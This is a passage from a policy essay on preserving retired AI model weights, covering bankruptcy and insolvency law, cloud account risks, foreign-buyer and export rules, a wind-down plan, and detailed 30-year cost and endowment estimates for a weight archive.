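In its bankruptcy, 23andMe argued that a permissive privacy policy freed it from state laws on transferring personal data. The judge disagreed and held that a bankrupt business generally has to obey ordinary restrictions on transferring its property. He cited a case in which a trustee could not sell certificates in a farm cooperative without the consent of the cooperative's board. This reasoning could help an archive, because a restriction that a developer places on its weights years before bankruptcy might also survive, although no court is known to have ruled on one.

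The comparison with 23andMe has limits. State laws give customers rights over their genetic data, but no known US law gives anyone a right to have an AI model preserved. The objectors wanted to stop 23andMe's data from spreading, while an archive also has to prevent deletion. 23andMe's founder had enough money and interest to outbid a pharmaceutical company, but a set of obsolete models may attract no bidder.

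### Administration in England

In England, a company that cannot pay its debts can enter administration, which also stops most creditors from acting on their own.

| Question | US Chapter 11 | English administration |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company? | Usually its existing managers | An outside insolvency specialist |
| Who approves the sale of a business? | The court | Usually the administrator alone |
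| Can suppliers cancel contracts because of the insolvency? | Generally not | Generally not, since 2020 |
| Does a statute protect licensees of intellectual property? | Yes, section 365(n) | No direct equivalent |

An English administrator can sell the weights within days, before a university or former employee learns of the sale and can object. If the company is later dissolved, anything it still owns normally passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. The Crown could then own encrypted drives in a warehouse without having the keys or any plan to preserve the drives. A developer with a storage site in England should therefore make sure its preparations also work under English law.

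### When nobody pays the cloud bill

A small developer may run out of money and close without filing for bankruptcy. No automatic stay then protects its weights, and the cloud provider's ordinary terms apply.

The standard agreement that Amazon Web Services published in 2025 let the company suspend a customer that failed to pay or stopped operating normally, or terminate the agreement immediately by giving notice. Departing customers normally had 30 days to retrieve their data if they had paid what they owed, but this promise did not apply when Amazon terminated for cause. Under its standard terms, Microsoft generally kept a customer's data available for 90 days after a subscription ended, then had up to 90 more days to delete it. Large developers negotiate their own contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

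A developer can lose its archived weights without anyone deciding to delete them. Suppose the last employee with access to the billing account leaves on 1 March and the company's card expires in April. The provider emails an address that nobody reads, suspends the account in May and closes it in June. The weights could be gone by the end of the year, or much sooner. A second cloud account paid for with the same card would not prevent this.

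Offline drives last longer but can end up in the wrong hands. Many US states allow a storage company to auction a customer's goods to recover unpaid rent. A liquidator may also sell the archive's hardware security modules (HSMs) with the other office equipment. If an HSM still holds the wrapping key, the buyer has part of the archive's security system, and the HSM's passwords may be in paper files the developer left behind.

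### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review foreign purchases of US businesses for national security risks, and the president can block them. A full review can take 105 days: 45 for the initial review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president's decision. Character.AI expects to complete its sale 80 days after filing for bankruptcy. A trustee who is short of money may therefore prefer a lower domestic bid to a higher foreign one.

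CFIUS's authority is less clear when someone buys only a set of files and no business. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets the government review purchases of assets as well as companies, and requires notification of many share purchases in AI companies.

Export controls could still restrict the transfer of weights abroad, but the US rules have been unstable. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A developer's lawyers should check the current rules before any transfer, including one to its own storage site in another country.

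### Preparing for a creditor who objects

Outside bankruptcy, a successor clause is the simplest protection. The developer signs a contract with an independent institution, such as a university, and promises not to sell the archive unless the buyer accepts the same duties, including the duty to bind the next buyer. The clause should name the models, set a minimum period and require any owner who wants to delete a model to offer it to the institution first.

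This works well in an ordinary acquisition because the buyer can read the clause beforehand and the institution can sue if the buyer ignores it. In bankruptcy, a creditor will ask the company to reject the contract or sell the weights free of it. The institution can object but may get only money. Its position is stronger if the contract also gives it an immediate license and its own sealed copy, since it can then argue that section 365(n) protects rights it already has.

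Prepaid storage keeps the drives safe after the developer stops paying its bills. But if the contract allows a refund, a bankruptcy trustee will probably cancel the contract and collect the refund. The developer should pay a normal market price, make the payment non-refundable and have the institution sign the storage contract in its own name.

Splitting the key among custodians with different employers protects it from mass layoffs but not from a lawful sale. If the estate owns the weights, a court can order the custodians to hand over their shares. A custodian who refuses or destroys a share could be punished for contempt. The institution's copy therefore needs its own data key and its own custodians, so that a buyer who obtains the developer's keys cannot decrypt it.

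Bankruptcy is the worst trigger for handing over a copy, even though it is the obvious one. Section 363(l) lets a trustee sell property despite a clause that would take it away because the company became insolvent. According to materials from the American Bankruptcy Institute, such clauses may be enforceable if nobody files for bankruptcy, but a developer cannot count on that.

A bankruptcy trustee may also be able to undo a last-minute gift of the weights. The trustee can generally recover property that the company transferred for less than fair value in the two years before bankruptcy if the company was already insolvent or had too little capital to continue. State laws often extend this period to four years.

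Suppose a developer loses $25 million a month. If it transfers the copies when it has $150 million left, it will run out of money six months later, well within the two-year period. If it transfers them when it has $750 million left, it has 30 months and probably a better case that it was solvent. But a sudden disaster could make any such forecast useless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an unexpected liability of about $20 billion could have bankrupted several AI startups, given their valuations at the time.

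The safest time for the developer to transfer a sealed copy of each model is therefore when the model is retired, while the developer is still financially healthy and has reasons for the transfer unrelated to its finances. A creditor could later complain that the company gave away something valuable. The company can answer that it kept the original and that the institution may not sell or run its copy for, say, 20 years. If the sealed copy lowers a $10 million sale price by 2%, creditors lose $200,000, which gives them a much weaker objection than losing the whole asset would.

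The recipient should be a nonprofit, because creditors generally cannot force a US nonprofit into bankruptcy. If a nonprofit does go bankrupt, it can sell property only in accordance with the other laws that govern such transfers, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. A developer could instead use a commercial escrow agent, which holds the copy and releases it under agreed conditions.

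### A wind-down plan

A developer should write its plan while it is still profitable and give copies to its lawyers, its custodians and the institution. The plan should cover both bankruptcy and closure without bankruptcy.

1. **On the first day,** block all deletions, and confirm that at least two people can log in to every storage and billing account.
2. **Within a week,** give the trustee or administrator a list of the models, sites, custodians and bills due in the next six months. The list should also identify copies that belong to someone else.
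3. **Before any equipment sale,** remove the archive's drives and HSMs from the list of items for sale.
4. **Before the auction,** ask the court to require bidders to name their owners and say whether they will keep the retired models. Let serious bidders test a model in a remote environment, without giving them a copy.
5. **After the court approves a buyer,** deliver the encrypted files first. Once the buyer has compared their hashes with the manifest, hold a key ceremony with its new custodians.
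6. **After the buyer completes a restart test,** destroy the seller's remaining keys and copies, except those the institution owns.
7. **If nobody bids,** ask the court to let the institution buy the archive for a small sum or take it over when the trustee abandons it.

A creditor can object to any expense in this plan, so the developer should pay for as much of the plan as possible in advance. Listing the models and making sure the drives aren't auctioned with the office furniture costs little and protects the value of assets that creditors may want to sell.

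The plan should treat the most dangerous models separately. Haggstrom's argument for deleting a model with an extreme ability is stronger when the company guarding it is about to close. If neither a buyer nor the institution can protect such a model, the company should ask the court for permission to destroy the model's keys. Employees should not destroy them on their own, because after a bankruptcy filing they would be destroying the estate's property.

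## What the archive costs and how to fund it

A wind-down plan only works if someone has set money aside for it, and the amount needed depends on what the archive costs in an ordinary year. Cloud companies publish prices for storage and computers, but archivists, secure rooms, key drills and audits have no public price list, so the figures below for those items are assumptions that a developer should replace with its own. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

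### One model in three copies

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, charges about $1 per terabyte per month for its cheapest storage class, according to its *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. Storing one copy of a 2 TB model costs about $24 a year, and storing three costs about $71 if other providers charge the same.

Retrieving the 2 TB copy and downloading it costs about $187, almost as much as storing it for eight years. The slowest retrieval costs about $5. AWS's *Amazon S3* explains that the customer also pays the standard rate for a temporary copy, which comes to about $11 for a week. Sending the files over the internet at 9 cents per gigabyte adds $171, although AWS may waive this fee for a customer who leaves altogether.

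Checking a copy without downloading it is cheaper. In AWS's example, computing checksums for 2,000 GB costs about €8, so a yearly check with retrieval comes to roughly $25 per copy. But AWS does the hashing, so a developer that doesn't want to rely on AWS has to pay for the download.

The larger costs come at retirement. A restart test needs four servers with eight H100 processors each. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists one such server at $41.53 an hour, so running all four for 48 hours costs about $8,000. A developer should run the test on its own disconnected machines, but the rental price is a fair measure of what the machine time is worth.

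| Cost of one model over 30 years | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Three cloud copies | $2,140 |
| Yearly checks | $25 per copy | $2,250 |
| One full download | Retrieval, temporary copy and transfer | $190 |
| First restart test | 32 processors for 48 hours | $8,000 |
| Preparing the files and instructions | Four weeks of an engineer's time (assumed) | $23,000 |
| **Total** | | **$35,580** |

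Storage is 6% of the total, and almost 90% falls due in the first few months.

### The costs that all models share

A single model would also need guarded sites, custodians and someone in charge. These costs hardly change with the number of models.

| Shared cost | Basis | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.5 full-time posts at $300,000 (assumed) | $750,000 |
| Secure sites | Three at $40,000 (assumed) | $120,000 |
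| Outside audit | One a year (assumed) | $100,000 |
| Custodians and key drill | Seven people at $10,000 (assumed) | $70,000 |
| Algorithm migration | $300,000 every ten years (assumed) | $30,000 |
| HSMs | Two at $1.45 an hour | $25,000 |
| Later software and restart tests | Five software setups | $18,000 |
| Tape drives and disconnected computers | $60,000 every ten years (assumed) | $6,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,119,000** |

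The HSM price is an old launch price from AWS's announcement of its rented HSMs, written by its employee Jeff Barr. An archive that follows the advice to own its HSMs will need a quote from a manufacturer.

If the archive starts with 20 models and gains ten at the end of each year, it will hold 320 models after 30 years, or 640 TB per copy. Preparing and testing them costs $31,000 per model, or $9.9 million in total. The shared costs add $33.6 million.

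An archive of this kind would normally use tape. TechRadar's *Tape storage is not dead yet* gives a price of $275 to $315 for an LTO-10 cartridge, or about $10 per terabyte for the 30 TB version. Recording three copies of every model, and re-recording them every ten years, would cost about $38,000 over the whole period, compared with $353,000 for cloud storage.

The archive costs $43.5 million over 30 years. The first year costs about $2 million because 30 models need preparing, and each later year costs about $1.4 million. Staff and custodians account for 73% of the total, the sites for 8%, audits and processor time for 7% each, and tape for less than 0.1%.

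The total depends most on the staffing assumption. It falls to $30 million with one post instead of 2.5, and rises to $66 million with five. Tape is a negligible part of both totals. Anthropic calls preservation low-cost, which is plainly true of the files and defensible for the whole archive, since $1.4 million a year is about what AWS charges to rent 32 H100 processors.

### Keeping checkpoints or models ready to serve

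A developer that kept 100 full training checkpoints of each model would store 1,200 TB per model instead of 2 TB. Tape for the same 320 models would then cost $23 million over 30 years, about a third of the new total. Cloud storage would cost $212 million.

The tapes would also need many more drives. At the end of the period each site would hold 384,000 TB, and one drive reading 400 megabytes per second would take about 30 years to read it all. Checking all the data every year would keep about 30 drives per site running continuously, and someone would have to load and repair them.

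Most of this space goes to optimizer state and nearly identical checkpoints. Ten sets of intermediate weights without the optimizer state take up 20 TB per model and still let researchers see how the model developed. Storing those sets on tape costs $384,000 over 30 years.

Keeping a model ready to answer questions costs far more than storing it. Keeping one model on standby on four H100 servers costs $1.46 million a year, about as much as the entire archive. A single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 processors has just enough memory for the weights and costs $984,000 a year. Keeping every model in the growing archive on H100 servers would cost $7.2 billion over 30 years, even if nobody used them.

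Running models by appointment avoids most of the cost of keeping them available all year. Running a model on four servers for one week a year costs $28,000. Researchers would have to plan ahead, and devoted users could talk to a model only during its scheduled week instead of every day.

Rental prices are also rising. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports that AWS raised prices on 1 July for the second time that year. The H100 server that cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 now costs $41.53, and AWS scheduled another price update for October 2026.

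### How much money would pay for storage forever

In 2010 Serge Goldstein of Princeton University described a service that stored data permanently for a single payment. He calculated that charging double the initial cost would be enough. This is true if each new set of disks costs half as much as the last, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

David Rosenthal, an engineer at Stanford University Libraries, was skeptical. He pointed out on DSHR's Blog in 2014 that Princeton charged $3,000 per terabyte when a shop sold disks for $50 per terabyte. He wrote that Princeton either was paying far too much for disks or did not trust its own calculation.

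Such a payment is an endowment, a sum that earns interest while it pays the bills. The simplest formula for its size is

E = C / (r + d)

C is the first year's cost, r is the yearly return after inflation, and d is the rate at which the cost falls each year, also after inflation. If each year's bill is due at the end of the year, paying the first takes C/(1 + r) today, paying the second takes C(1 − d)/(1 + r)², and so on. Adding up this endless series gives C/(r + d).

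The table assumes a return of 2%. Lauhoff and Shahidi found in *Data Storage Trends* (2026) that the price of tape fell by 14% a year from 2012 to 2025. A decline of 3% a year is closer to what cloud customers have seen recently, because AWS has charged the same for its cheapest storage class since 2019 and the real price has fallen only through inflation.

| Cloud storage in three copies | First year | Endowment if cost falls 14% a year | If it falls 3% | If it never falls |
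|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $71 | $446 | $1,426 | $3,564 |
| 320 models | $22,800 | $143,000 | $456,000 | $1.1 million |

Even the most cautious of these figures is affordable. But the formula assumes that r and d stay constant forever and that their sum is positive. If storage became 2% more expensive every year, no endowment would be large enough.

*The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) presents a more realistic model, which follows data through 100 years of varying interest rates and successive disks. When storage prices fell by 25% a year, adding only about 10% to the endowment turned almost certain failure into almost certain survival. When prices fell more slowly, the endowment needed was much larger and harder to predict. The researchers had not checked their prototype models against real archives and warned readers not to rely on the exact results.

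The same paper criticizes using one average interest rate. Suppose an archive costs $600,000 a year and this never falls. At a 2% return, it needs $30 million. If the return is equally likely to be 1% or 3% forever, the average return is still 2%, but the archive needs $60 million at 1% and $20 million at 3%, an average of $40 million.

Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* objects that too many endowment plans assume storage will keep getting cheaper forever, even though every exponential trend eventually levels off. The objection applies more strongly to a weight archive's wages, which make up most of its costs and tend to rise faster than inflation. Covering the shared costs of $1.1 million a year would take an endowment of $56 million if they stayed level, and $112 million if they rose by 1% a year.

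### What happened to storage prices in 2025 and 2026

Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work on tape at IBM, put 2025 prices at about $70 per terabyte for flash memory, $15 for hard disks and $2 for the previous generation of tape. The tape price is for data that the drive can compress to 40% of its size. Encrypted weights don't compress, so the price for an archive was about $5 per terabyte. The current generation, LTO-10, costs twice as much.

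Disk prices have risen even faster because AI data centers are buying most of the supply. By early 2026, Western Digital and Seagate had allocated nearly all their output for the year, and Western Digital had one agreement that ran through 2028 (heise online's *WD and Seagate confirm*). Gear Live (2026) reported in September that the price of an 8 TB disk had risen from about $200 to $400 in a year. Kannisto (2026), who heads a small Estonian cloud provider, wrote in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing* that large enterprise disks had more than tripled in price. A threefold rise cancels about eight years of the earlier 13% yearly decline.

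Memory became more expensive too. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices would rise by 15–20% for flash and 10–15% for ordinary working memory in the last quarter of 2026. The rise may be ending. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported in November that suppliers saw no more room to raise flash prices after about 18 months of increases. TrendForce expects price increases for working memory to shrink to 0–5% per quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

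Such a jump happened in 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make disk drives and prices doubled almost overnight. In simulations by Rosenthal and colleagues, a one-year doubling mattered a lot when prices were otherwise falling slowly, and most of all when it came just as the disks needed replacing. It hardly mattered when prices were otherwise falling fast.

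A developer can protect itself against higher tape prices by buying tapes a year or two before it needs them. Even if tape cost three times as much for the whole 30 years, the archive's total cost would rise by only $77,000, less than the price of one audit. The increase would matter only to a developer that keeps every checkpoint.

New storage media are unlikely to lower costs soon. UC Santa Cruz's *Archival Storage* suggests that glass and synthetic DNA may transform the market, but Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no workable alternative to tape, disk and flash for ten years.

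### Who pays, and who pays when revenue stops

Most developers would pay from the yearly budget. This requires no capital, and at $1.4 million the archive is a small item for a large company. But the funding ends when the company's revenue does, and it is easy to cut before then because nobody notices for years that an audit or a restart test didn't happen.

A ring-fenced reserve avoids this. An outside trust or the institution that holds the sealed copies should own it, since creditors could claim money that still belonged to the developer. If the developer closed, the archive would cost less to run because no new models would arrive. With one staff position, an audit every two years and no more restart tests, it would need about $600,000 a year. The reserve below is assumed to earn 2% a year after inflation, with costs staying level.

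| How long the reserve must last | Full shared costs | After closure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $10.1 million | $5.4 million |
| 30 years | $25.1 million | $13.4 million |
| Forever | $56 million | $30 million |

A $5.4 million reserve is probably the best value of these. It gives the institution ten years to find a buyer, a donor or another archive. But the models may gradually become unusable without restart tests, so the institution should budget separately for one last port to current hardware.

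Insurance could pay for new equipment after a fire, or for an emergency re-encryption, but it cannot restore a model whose last copy is gone. Ordinary policies also lapse when the customer stops paying premiums. A surety bond is closer to what an archive needs, because a third party guarantees to pay if the developer fails to meet its obligations. US landfill operators must use bonds, trust funds or similar arrangements to guarantee that money will be available to close their sites. No insurer is known to offer a bond for model weights, and the first to do so would have little data for setting a price.

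In a pooled facility, several developers share buildings, guards and staff but keep separate keys. If a facility for four developers cost 50% more than one for a single developer, each would pay $420,000 a year instead of $1.1 million. If one of them failed, the other three could keep its models safe for an extra $140,000 a year each. However, a successful break-in could expose four companies' models, and rivals would have to trust one another's choice of staff.

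These arrangements work well together. A developer can pay for routine work from its yearly budget and add to the outside reserve each time it retires a model. With 320 models, contributions of $17,000 each would add up to the $5.4 million, even without interest. Early contributions should be larger, since the company could fail long before it retires its 320th model.

### Ways to spend less

| Cut | Saving over 30 years | What the archive loses |
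|---|---|---|
| Ten sets of intermediate weights instead of 100 full checkpoints | $22.7 million, if the developer would otherwise keep them all | The ability to resume training, and most stages of the model's development |
| Share a facility with three other developers | $21 million | Separation from other companies' security failures |
| One staff post fewer | $9 million | Cover for illness and departures; two-person rules become hard to follow |
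| Keep half the models | $5 million | 160 models, permanently |
| Test one newly retired model in ten | $2.3 million | The chance to find missing files in the others while their engineers are still there |
| Audit every three years | $2 million | Early warning of neglect |
| Two sites instead of three | $1.2 million | Safety from accidents: with yearly checks, the 30-year risk of losing a given model rises from 0.02% to 1.2% in the earlier example |

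Deleting half the models saves only 11% of the total cost, because the guards and custodians have to stay for the rest. For the same reason, tiered protection saves less than a developer might expect. The developer could move its less sensitive models to cheap cloud storage and keep only the ten most dangerous under strict guard, but those ten would still need nearly all the shared staff and equipment. Tiering is more useful for deciding which models to test, check and re-encrypt first. But it also adds the risk that someone puts a dangerous model in the wrong tier.

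Publishing old weights has a similar limit. If the developer published each model ten years after retirement, about 100 of the 320 would still be secret at the end, and the shared costs would hardly change. The large saving comes only when no secret weights remain. A developer that has stopped making new models could reach that point by publishing its harmless models and moving the rest to another archive, though it could never recall the weights it had published.

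Sharing an archive is usually the least harmful way to save money, because it reduces the largest costs without giving up any model. It may also be a small developer's only realistic option.

### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Critics can fairly ask why anyone should spend $1.4 million a year on 320 unused models, most of which may never run again. At the salary assumed here, the same money would employ almost five safety researchers. If the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, a common estimate, the money could instead save about 280 lives a year.

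One reply is that deletion is irreversible, whereas a developer can close an archive later if better uses for the money appear. The archive costs an average of $136,000 per model over 30 years across its 320 models. That is worth paying if each model has a 1% chance of providing research results, legal evidence or other benefits worth at least $13.6 million.

Another reply is that a company that closed its archive would probably spend the savings on more computing power, not on malaria nets. This is likely true, but it only shows that the archive is no worse than the company's other spending. A critic can answer that the company should give the money away instead of spending it on either.

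The case for preservation also varies with what the money buys. It is very strong for the tapes, which cost $120 to $180 per model over 30 years, and strong for adding another model to an existing archive, which costs about $31,000. It is weak for keeping unused models on standby, which costs $1.46 million a year per model, unless users or researchers are willing to pay.

The case for a small company building its own archive is also weak. With three retired models, the shared costs would come to $11 million per model over 30 years. Such a company should pay for a place in someone else's facility, or give sealed copies and a modest reserve to an institution that already runs one.
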